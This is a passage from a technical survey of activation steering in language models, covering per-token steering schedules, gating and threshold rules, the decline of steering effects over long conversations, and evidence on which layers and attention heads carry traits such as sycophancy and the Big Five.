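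Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the last token is usually a question mark, which has much the same activation in every question. They took each vector from the same token position where they added it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a question mark is a bad source for a vector or a bad place to apply one. In a chat prompt, the last token is often a line break from the template, which might have the same weakness.

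A steering vector doesn't seem to need to be applied at the same token positions it was computed from, since Panickssery and colleagues' answer-letter vectors worked on whole responses. Matching the positions may still help, because activations at a line break may differ from those at ordinary words for reasons unrelated to the trait. Averaging over many response tokens may also give a less noisy vector than taking the difference at one token.

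An engineer could test this for a particular trait by making one vector from the last prompt token, one from all the prompt tokens where the examples differ, and one from the response. Applying each vector separately to the last prompt token, the whole prompt and the response gives nine combinations. At seven strengths and 200 responses per setting, the test takes 12,600 responses. It should use a layer early enough for prompt steering to work, and compare trait scores at equal coherence. If the response vector works as well on the prompt as the two prompt vectors do, the engineer can keep only that vector and choose separately where to apply it.

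## Steering some generated tokens more than others

An engineer can apply the same steering at every generated token, steer only the first one or two, reduce the strength as the response continues, or set it separately for each token. A response that has begun in the right tone may need less steering later, but constant steering doesn't adjust for what the model has already written.

### Steering at the start and fading out

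Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) made an early comparison of these schedules in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They steered the language, safety and formality of answers from Mistral 7B Instruct by adding differences in mean activations to every attention head in every layer. Each generation step had its own vector, so the fifth token of the response received a vector made from activations at the fifth step of the example answers.

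Start steering adds the vector only at the first step, and fixed steering uses the same α throughout. Fading steering lowers α in a straight line to zero:

α_i = α_max × (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

Here i is the step number and M is the total number of steps. With α_max = 2 and M = 200, the strength is 2 at the first token, about 1 halfway through and 0 at the last.

Start steering did poorly on everything except safe and formal answers, which the model gives by default. When the researchers steered towards Italian and asked for two types of desert biome, the first token was "Due", Italian for "two". The model then continued as if the word were English, with "Due to the arid climate".

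Fixed steering worked much better, and for several properties a larger α gave more control. But it also raised perplexity, and at α = 4 the answer to the desert question was Italian words in a meaningless order. Fading steering kept most of the control with lower perplexity at the same α, although perplexity was still high for safety and formality at large α.

Part of that advantage comes from steering less overall. A strength that falls steadily from α_max to zero averages half of α_max, so fading steering at α = 2 is closer in total to fixed steering at α = 1 than at α = 2. Perplexity is also a doubtful guide to fluency here, because Scalena and colleagues report it relative to answers the model gives after seeing examples of the desired property. For the desert question, the fluent answer from start steering scored 26.75, far worse than the 5.09 for meaningless Italian, because it was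 in English.

### Letting the predictions set the strength

Their own method, Dynamic Activation Composition, chooses α at each step. It runs the model once without steering and once with α = 2, keeps the most likely next tokens from both runs, and computes

α_i = min(KL(p₀, p₂), 2)

where p₀ and p₂ are the probabilities of those tokens without and with steering. Suppose only two words are likely. If the unsteered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the steered model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the KL divergence is 1.76, so the method steers hard. Once the text is in Italian, both runs might favour the same word, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in one and 0.7 and 0.3 in the other. The divergence is then only 0.02, and the method barely steers.

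Scalena and colleagues tested this method by steering the output language together with either unsafe or informal content. In most cases, this method gave the best balance of control and perplexity. The steering strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens, once the model had written a few whole words in the target language or had begun to comply with an unsafe request.

The rule has the same weakness as choosing a layer by output sensitivity, because it steers strongly even at tokens where α = 2 only breaks the text. It also needs up to three model runs per token: one unsteered, one at α = 2 and one at the chosen strength.

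### Where a trait instruction acts

Heyman and Vandeputte looked for a better schedule by measuring how much a trait instruction in the prompt changes the activations at each token of a response. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The strong changes tended to come at sentence markers and at branching points, where the response could become more or less sycophantic. For example, in a reply to someone who complains that holidays have become too commercial, the model can begin to praise the user at the start of a new sentence but not in the middle of a set phrase.

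This doesn't fit well with a schedule that fades out, because branching points occur throughout a response. An engineer who stops steering after the first sentence would miss most of them. Scalena and colleagues found that steering mattered mainly at the start, perhaps because of the kind of property they steered. A few Italian words make more Italian very likely, but after a sycophantic opening the model can still disagree in the third sentence. Their experiments used one model and no personality traits, so they don't show how quickly the steering strength could fall for humour or sycophancy.

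Heyman and Vandeputte's rule sets the strength from the token's own activation:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, with λ(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector w and the number b form a small probe that estimates how much steering a token needs, and α still scales the steering overall. If w = (0, 1) and b = −2, a token with h = (3, 5) gets a strength of 3α, while a token with h = (4, 1) gets none. Training fits w, b and v together so that the steered activations match those produced by the trait instruction. In the persona tests, a penalty also makes the probe less likely to output zero for every token.

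The table compares this rule with a constant strength. Both steer the question and the response and use the same training objective. The scores are averages for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Model and coherence level | One layer, constant | One layer, set by token | All layers, constant | All layers, set by token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, coherence 80 | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
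| Llama-3.1-8B, coherence 80 | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coherence 80 | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompting's coherence | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting's coherence | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompting's coherence | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 |

When one layer was steered, varying the steering strength by token raised the trait score by 10 to 12 points at coherence 80 and by 9 to 25 points at the stricter level. The gain almost disappeared when all layers were steered. Scores then had little room left to improve at coherence 80 but some at the stricter level, where the results were mixed.

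Later layers may partly replace the probe by varying the strength of steering across tokens. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the changes at layer 26 had begun to resemble the uneven pattern that a prompt produces. They suggest that the model redistributes the effect of the constant vector towards the tokens where it is appropriate.

The probe also adds parameters to fit, so some of the single-layer gain may come from this flexibility rather than from steering the right tokens. Shuffling the strengths among the tokens of a response would test this while keeping the total strength the same. If the trait score at equal coherence didn't fall, it wouldn't matter which tokens were steered more.

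Results on other tasks varied. For AxBench topics, with vectors trained to match prompted activations at one layer, the rule raised the overall score from 0.31 to 0.37 in Gemma-2-2B and made no difference in Gemma-2-9B. With all layers steered, it raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87 in the 2B model and from 1.05 to 1.12 in the 9B model, so steering all layers seems to nearly eliminate the gain only for the personas.

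For formatting instructions, the rule looked far better than constant steering at one layer. With vectors trained to make correct responses more likely, the four models followed 55% to 66% of instructions under the rule and 11% to 19% under constant steering. But every method ran at α = 1, and constant steering had little effect on three of the models at that strength. A larger α might have narrowed the gap.

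### Steering only where the content calls for it

Constant steering also affects responses that have nothing to do with the trait. A model steered away from toxicity receives the same push while it explains photosynthesis. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to each steered layer to avoid this. For a steering vector, their rule is

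t′ = t + g(t) λ v

where t is the token's activation, λ is the overall strength, and g(t) is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 2, a token with a gate value of 0.9 receives 1.8 times the vector, and a token with a value of 0.05 receives a tenth of it.

The gate is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones, using the average activation of each sentence because individual words had no toxicity labels. They first reduced the activations to five dimensions to keep the classifier from fitting noise in so few examples.

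They then looked for the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value. These are the toxicity scores, in per cent, on prompts designed to provoke toxic text:

| Steering | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference in means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
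| Difference in means with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

The gate helped in all three models because it weakened the steering on ordinary text, which allowed a larger λ on toxic text. But neither limit measures the quality of the steered responses, and a second experiment suggests that this omission matters.

In that experiment, the researchers used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content and steered the model away from them. Without steering, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a story about an old man and his two sons. With ungated steering, it discussed programming instead. With the gate, it told a story about an old man with many children, even though λ was twice as high. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit and produced nonsense about text files. The gate therefore prevented the damage from strong steering on the unrelated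 prompt but not on the related one. These are single examples, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

Gating is also easier for suppressing a trait than for adding one. A gate for toxicity can stay closed until toxic content appears, but a gate that adds humour wherever text isn't funny would be open almost all the time. To limit humour to casual conversation, an engineer would have to train the gate to detect the setting instead, using one set of casual messages and one of serious questions.

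### Thresholds and neutral text

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decide whether to steer each token based on how far its activation lies along the steering vector. They wanted to restore honesty or compassion in models instructed in their system prompts to be dishonest or dismissive. Both of their rules leave a token's activation unchanged if it is already on the desired side of a threshold. Otherwise, one rule moves the activation to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the threshold, so that activations further on the wrong side move further.

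Suppose the threshold is 2, the target is 5, and uniform steering adds 4. The table shows where four tokens end up.

| Position before steering | Uniform | Fixed target | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Uniform steering leaves the most dishonest token on the wrong side and pushes the most honest one to an extreme value.

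At their best settings for a single reply, all three methods substantially restored honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B, the main model tested. They differed more in their effect on general ability. Uniform steering lowered performance on MMLU and on two tests of written answers, even at the strength Herbster and colleagues chose as best. Reflection preserved general ability best, and the fixed-target rule did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty.

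That exception shows how a token-specific rule can fail. In Llama, activations for neutral text fell around or below the honesty threshold, so the rule classified ordinary questions as dishonest and moved their tokens all the way to the target. Reflection barely moves a token just below the threshold, which probably explains why it did less harm. Herbster and colleagues had trained the threshold only on honest and dishonest answers, without neutral text. The gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues is better protected against this failure because its training set includes neutral text. Before using either rule, an engineer should record how often it steers tokens in unrelated text.

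### Steering that builds up over a conversation

A setting that works for one reply can fail later in a conversation. Herbster and colleagues had a steered copy of a model talk to an unsteered copy playing the user. In 40 ten-turn conversations about emotional problems, uniform steering kept the model compassionate, but its coherence declined and it repeated itself more than it did under the two threshold rules. Coherence held up under both of those rules. In 20 five-turn conversations about honesty, coherence held up under all three methods, although uniform steering again produced the most repetition.

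In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper decline over 20 turns. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five AxBench topics, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, in 30 conversations per method, keeping the KV cache between turns. They tested the difference in means and a vector from which they had removed directions that vary at least as much in texts about other topics as in texts about the target topic. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge rated at least 1 out of 2, averaged separately over the first three and the last three turns.

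| Method | On topic, first turns | On topic, last turns | Fluent, first turns | Fluent, last turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 51 | 50 | 65 | 13 |
| Cleaned vector | 95 | 98 | 98 | 83 |
| Prompt asking for the topic | 91 | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsteered | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

With the difference in means, the topic stayed as common as before, but almost none of the replies were still fluent. A fluency rating of 0 means the text is incomprehensible or repetitive, and Xenos and colleagues report that these replies fell into repetition loops. With the prompt, the text remained fluent but the topic faded.

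About a third of the early replies steered with the difference in means already failed on fluency. The researchers chose the steering strength based on the first turn, so a lower strength might have worked for longer. Results with the cleaned vector show that uniform steering doesn't always cause such a steep decline.

#### Stored activations or repeated words

Xenos and colleagues link the decline to the persistent cache, where steered keys and values from earlier replies remain while each new reply is steered again. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* warns about this build-up. But the steered words also stay in the conversation, and a model with the same sentence three times in its context may well write it again. The comparison between steering methods can't separate these two causes.

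The words may be the cause, at least in long conversations. Suppose each user message has 30 tokens, each reply has 300, and an attention head spreads its attention evenly. Steered tokens receive 300/330, or 91%, of the attention by the end of the first reply and 5,700/6,300, or 90%, just before the twentieth, so their share hasn't grown.

Changes stored in the cache can't compound forever. Each time attention carries a change from one token to a later one, the change moves up at least one layer, so it can make at most as many of these steps as there are layers above the steered one. Changes in the generated text have no such limit, because each token the model writes is fed back in at the first layer. Real attention heads don't spread their attention evenly, so this argument justifies running a test but can't replace it.

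An engineer could test whether a loss of coherence comes from the steered activations stored in the cache or from the words already generated by running the same conversations in two ways. One version keeps the steered cache. The other clears the cache before each reply, has the unsteered model reprocess the whole conversation, and then steers only the new reply. This second version keeps the earlier words but removes the steered activations stored with them. If coherence holds up only in the second version, the stored activations caused the loss. If coherence falls equally in both, the earlier words caused it.

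This difference can also arise by accident. Some chat software keeps the cache between turns, while other software reprocesses the whole conversation. With response-only steering, earlier replies become prompt tokens when they are reprocessed, so they lose their steering. The same vector and strength could therefore behave differently in a test script and in a finished product.

### Tests for fading, repetition and decline

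An average score can hide a trait that fades within a response. If a joke-filled opening would score 90 for humour and a dry ending would score 30, a judge who reads the whole response might give it 60, the same as a mildly funny response throughout. An engineer can cut each response into three or four equal parts and have the judge score them separately. This test matters most for start steering, fading steering and prompt-only steering, where the steered tokens may influence the response less as it continues. The responses need to be as long as those in real use, since a 50-token answer may end before the trait fades.

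Repetition is easier to measure because it needs no judge. Herbster and colleagues measure the share of sentences that are very similar in meaning to one from an earlier turn, and the share of distinct four-unit sequences in a reply that have already appeared in an earlier turn, where the units may be words or tokens. If a reply has 200 distinct sequences and 50 appeared earlier, the second measure is 25%. Both measures rise in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so the steered model's scores should be compared with those of an unsteered model at the same turn. Applying the same measures within a single reply would catch loops there.

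Detecting a decline over turns requires long conversations. Herbster and colleagues chose their settings from single replies, requiring at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved unsteered model, but results with uniform steering still declined in later turns. Thirty conversations of 20 turns require 600 steered replies for each setting, or 4,200 for seven strengths. It helps to score the trait and coherence separately at each turn, because a combined score would fall both when a prompt's effect fades, which requires more steering, and when a vector causes loops, which requires less. For a chatbot, it makes sense to choose α by coherence in the last few turns, even if that makes the first reply less expressive.

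## What the results suggest about where dispositions are represented

A layer sweep shows where steering works best, but this doesn't settle where the model represents the trait. "Represented at layer 14" could mean that a researcher can read the trait from the activations at that layer, that steering there changes the trait, or that the model can't show the trait without that layer. Each claim needs its own experiment because none of them implies the others.

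### Reading, changing and needing

A researcher can test whether a layer's activations reveal a trait by training a simple classifier on them and checking whether it can tell new responses with the trait from those without it. Steering experiments test whether shifting the layer's activations changes the trait. To test whether the model needs the layer to show the trait, the researcher can disable part of the layer while the model is showing the trait and see whether the trait disappears.

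The residual stream carries information forward, so a trait can remain readable in layers where steering has little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trait direction that Izawa and colleagues measured stays almost the same from layer 20 to the last layer, so a classifier would probably detect the trait about as well at layer 25 as at layer 20. But in the *PERSONA* sweep of the same model, steering had a much weaker effect at layer 25 than at layer 20.

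Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in sparse autoencoder features. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model pairs of sentences describing opposite behaviour in the same situation, such as an extraverted and an introverted reaction, and selected features that were active much more often for one side. How closely a feature tracked the trait in the input did not always match how much steering with it changed the model's responses, so they kept only the features that passed both tests.

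Steering can also work at a layer that hasn't computed the trait, because the vector supplies the missing information. For example, Panickssery and colleagues' vector from layer 13 also worked when added at some earlier layers, which may only have passed it on to later layers that use it.

Successful steering at a layer does not show that the model needs that layer to produce the trait. Suppose two heads in different layers each add 6 to a number that tracks humour whenever the prompt asks for jokes, and the model jokes if the total is above 5. Without such a prompt, steering by adding 6 at either layer makes the model joke. With the prompt, disabling one head leaves the total at 6, so the model stops joking only if both heads are disabled.

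A component can also be necessary for a trait without being specific to it. If an attention head carries information from the system prompt to the response tokens, disabling it removes a prompted trait along with the effect of every other instruction in that prompt. A test of whether a component is necessary therefore also has to measure what else the model loses.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two tests of which layers matter for a fact. The first added noise to the subject of a factual statement, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where this best recovered the right answer. The second changed the fact by editing the weights of one layer. The layers where restoration worked best barely predicted where editing worked best.

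Later studies differ on whether location matters. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits at randomly chosen locations in a model could be as effective as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited location holds the behaviour. But in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues found that targeting the components that look up a fact made edits more robust and reduced side effects. The location of an edit may therefore matter for side effects even when edits at many locations would produce the intended change.

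### The case for a few heads

The best evidence that a model needs particular components for a trait comes from an ablation by Izawa and colleagues. They used system prompts to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show each trait, then zeroed the outputs of the heads that contributed most to each layer's trait vector, at every token of the prompt and response. They started with heads in layer 20, then added heads from layers 15 and 19.

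Zeroing the high-scoring heads sharply lowered trait scores, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. If trait scores had fallen because zeroing broke the model, coherence should have fallen too. Zeroing random heads did not lower trait scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern when its high-scoring heads were zeroed.

This is good evidence for specialised heads, but it doesn't show that a trait is confined to one layer. Getting the full drop in Qwen required zeroing heads in three layers, although Izawa and colleagues steer only the three heads in layer 20 for most traits. Zeroing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 had little effect, which they take as a sign that those layers matter less. But they appear to have zeroed these heads while the earlier ones were still zeroed and trait scores were already low. If a score has fallen from 90 to 15, zeroing the heads in layer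 24 can lower it by at most another 15 points, even if zeroing them first would have lowered it by 40. Repeating the test in reverse order would show whether those layers do matter less.

The experiment also covers only traits requested in a system prompt. The heads may carry the instruction to the response without storing a disposition. IFEval scores held up when Izawa and colleagues zeroed the heads in layers 20 and 15, so the heads don't seem to carry instructions in general, but they could still carry instructions about style. A model that flatters users without being instructed to might do so through other components. Zeroing the same heads in a model that became sycophantic through training would help test this.

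### Several layers in larger models

Izawa and colleagues also looked for trait heads in two larger models. The table shows where the trait direction turned sharply and which attention layers substantially raised trait scores when steered.

| Model | Sharp turn in the trait direction | Effective attention layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 20 | 20 (19 for hallucination) |
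| Gemma-3-12B | Several, depending on the trait | 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 27, 32 and 39 |

Both larger models still had heads that stood out within a layer, but these were spread across several layers. In Qwen3, the most effective layer differed between traits. The contribution score also became less reliable for finding effective heads. In layer 24 of Gemma, for example, heads 7 and 8 had clearly high contribution scores, but steering head 2 also raised trait scores substantially.

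Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to spread an ability over more layers. But the larger models also differ from the smaller ones in design. Gemma 3 combines two kinds of attention and rescales each block's output, while Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Comparing several sizes of one model family would separate the effect of size from that of design.

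The larger models have steering results but no zeroing results, so we don't know whether the trait in Gemma depends on all six layers or would remain if several were zeroed. Having many effective layers doesn't seem to make steering more harmful, since coherence in Gemma did not fall even at the strengths that gave the highest trait scores.

### The case for a gradual build-up

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far an instruction to show a trait moves the activations at each layer. The accumulated change grows with depth, then starts to level off around the layer that Chen and colleagues chose for steering. In absolute terms, the change is larger in later layers, so its size relative to the activations is probably what levels off. For example, if the change has length 10 where activations have length 50, and length 20 where they have length 100, it has doubled but is still 20% of their length.

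Within each model, the profile was nearly the same for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. This could mean that different traits build up in the same layers, or that any instruction about how to respond produces a similar profile. Measuring the effect of an instruction unrelated to personality, such as a length limit, would distinguish the two.

Despite their apparent differences, these measurements and the head study usually place the last major addition to the trait at a similar depth. Both papers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and in both models the last large local contribution usually comes close to the layer where Izawa and colleagues found a sharp turn.

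They differ more on the layers before that point. Heyman and Vandeputte found that several of them contribute substantially, which the other method could easily miss because cosine similarity detects only changes in direction. For example, if the trait difference entering a layer is (2, 0) and the layer adds (4, 0), the result is (6, 0). The difference has tripled in length but kept its direction, so cosine similarity doesn't detect the change.

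A large change in activations does not necessarily mean a large change in the trait, because an instruction to be humorous may also affect how the model represents the length, vocabulary or difficulty of its answer. The profile shows where a trait prompt has effects, but only removing the local contributions would show which of those effects the trait depends on.

Later layers also transform a trait vector instead of carrying it to the output unchanged. As described earlier, steering Llama-3.2-3B at one layer makes an unnatural change that later layers seem to partly undo, and Heyman and Vandeputte report similar trends for other models and traits. This suggests that later layers help turn the vector into normal trait behaviour, which would be hard to explain if the steered layer produced that behaviour alone.

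#### Matching a prompt at every layer

Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors for all layers, with a strength that varied by token, and these vectors matched the prompted activations most closely. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, steering with them matched the activations under a sycophancy prompt better than a differently worded sycophancy prompt did. Steering at every layer can therefore reproduce much of what a prompt does inside the model.

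But the second prompt is an easier standard to beat than it seems. The vectors were trained on responses to five different instructions, so they may have learned what the instructions have in common. Let a and b be the activations under two wordings, μ the average over all wordings, and s² the average squared distance from μ. If the wordings vary independently, then on average

‖a − μ‖² = s² and ‖a − b‖² = 2s²

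Vectors that reproduced only the average would therefore have about 71% of the second prompt's error. The result shows that steering all layers can capture the effect that several prompts share, but not that the model needs every layer to produce the trait.

### How much the Big Five directions overlap

To study how traits relate to each other, Bhandari and colleagues built one direction for each Big Five trait and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, three components explained 93.4% to 96.3% of the variance. They conclude that the traits share a low-dimensional space.

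These percentages are weaker evidence of overlap between the traits than they look. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average vector first, which leaves five vectors spanning at most four dimensions. Five unrelated vectors of equal length would vary equally along all four, so three components would explain 75% of the variance.

Three components can explain even more of the variance if the vectors have different lengths. When one of five unrelated vectors is only 30% as long as the other four, three components explain about 92%. The lengths probably differ here, because each vector is a weighted average of unit-length directions from many layers, and the average is shorter when those directions differ. The first component explained 50% to 56% of the variance, compared with 25% for unrelated vectors of equal length, but that share would rise to 53% if one of the unrelated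 vectors were twice as long as the others. The cosine similarity between each pair of trait vectors would measure overlap more directly.

The analysis also can't link a trait to a particular layer, because Bhandari and colleagues combined the layers before comparing the traits. Any overlap between the trait directions could come partly from the examples. For instance, if high extraversion, high agreeableness and low neuroticism all produced cheerful text, their directions could share a component for cheerfulness.

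#### What overlap would mean for off-target traits

If trait directions overlap to the same extent at every layer, choosing another layer won't remove the overlap. Suppose the vectors for extraversion and agreeableness, e and a, both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding αe then also moves the activations by 0.6α along a. An engineer could remove the overlap by steering with

e′ = e − 0.6a

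This vector doesn't move the activations along a, but it moves them only 64% as far along e as the original vector does. Matching the original push towards extraversion takes about 1.56 times the strength, which may damage the text more. Some off-target changes may also remain, since angles between vectors predict them poorly.

The overlap might differ between layers, so choosing a layer with less overlap could limit side effects. An engineer can compute the similarities at every layer from activations already collected for the vectors, then test the most promising layers by scoring off-target traits.

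Some off-target changes may be hard to separate from the trait itself. When Zhang and colleagues steered with a single feature for extraversion, their model did better on social tasks such as teamwork and worse on managing details. Steering with an openness feature improved creativity but weakened performance on structured tasks such as managing responsibilities. They note that these trade-offs resemble findings about human personality. The model may have learned them from human writing, so steering at a different layer might not remove them.

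### Where trait features appear in the text

Zhang and colleagues also mapped which tokens activate the personality features. Some features were active on trait-related words and phrases, some at conjunctions, commas and full stops, and some at both. In their view, features are active at punctuation because personality is a broad property that the model has to piece together from a whole passage. This is plausible because a comma or full stop comes after the words it closes off, so attention can collect their meaning there for later tokens to use.

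The selection method makes it less likely that the chosen features respond to punctuation whatever the text is about, as many features in language models might. The paired sentences had the same structure and differed in the behaviour they described, so a feature that responded to every comma would be active equally often on both sides and fail the first test. Still, the maps show only one chosen feature for each trait, and other features may behave differently.

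The maps fit the finding by Heyman and Vandeputte that trait prompts act strongly at sentence markers. However, one study examined descriptions of behaviour and the other examined responses that the model wrote in character. Neither study shows that steering only at punctuation would be enough. An engineer could test this by steering only the punctuation tokens in a response, then steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead, and comparing trait scores at equal coherence.

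### Which account fits best

The evidence best fits a trait that builds up over several layers, with a large contribution from a few attention heads in the middle of the model. The residual stream then carries the result to later layers, which turn it into words. This would explain why zeroing a few heads has a strong effect and why middle layers do well in sweeps. It would also explain why steering all layers works, since that can reproduce the build-up step by step.

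The results fit less well with a single location for each trait, because Qwen2.5 had important heads in three layers and the larger models had several effective layers. The best layer varied from prompt to prompt, which is further evidence against a single location, though much of that variation may be noise. The results also fit poorly with an even spread over all layers, since random heads had so little effect. The evidence is strongest for prompted traits in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and these conclusions could be wrong for dispositions that come from training.

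#### An experiment to separate the accounts

A better ablation would disable heads in each candidate layer separately and then together. The table shows what three accounts predict for a model with important heads in layers 14 and 18. The numbers are invented, based on a trait score of 80 with the trait prompt and 10 without it.

| Heads disabled | Trait depends on layer 14 only | Each layer adds half | Each layer has a full copy |
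| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 14 | 10 | 45 | 80 |
| Layer 18 | 80 | 45 | 80 |
| Both layers | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Disabling each layer separately distinguishes the accounts. Disabling both layers together gives the same result under every account, so an experiment that only adds more heads to the disabled set can fail to distinguish them.

The researcher could replace the heads' outputs with natural ones rather than set them to zero, which can give later layers unusual inputs. Two copies of the model, one with the trait instruction and one without it, process the same response token by token. At each step, the researcher replaces the chosen heads' outputs in the first copy with those from the second. If the trait disappears but the model stays coherent and still follows its other instructions, the prompted trait depends on what those heads contribute.

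The researcher should also run the swap in the other direction, putting the prompted outputs into the unprompted copy. The share of the trait that this restores is

(score after the swap − unprompted score) / (prompted score − unprompted score)

If the swap raises the score from 10 to 52, the heads restore 42/70, or 60%, of the prompt's effect. Necessary heads may restore very little by themselves if they depend on contributions from other layers.

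Four candidate layers give 15 possible combinations. Testing swaps at each combination in both directions, with 200 responses per direction, would take 6,000 responses per trait. Training a classifier and steering at the same four layers, with the same questions, would show how well classifier accuracy and steering effects at a layer predict whether the trait depends on that layer. The swaps could then be repeated between a model trained to be sycophantic and its original version, with no trait prompt in either. If the same heads mattered there, they would be doing more than carrying instructions from the prompt.
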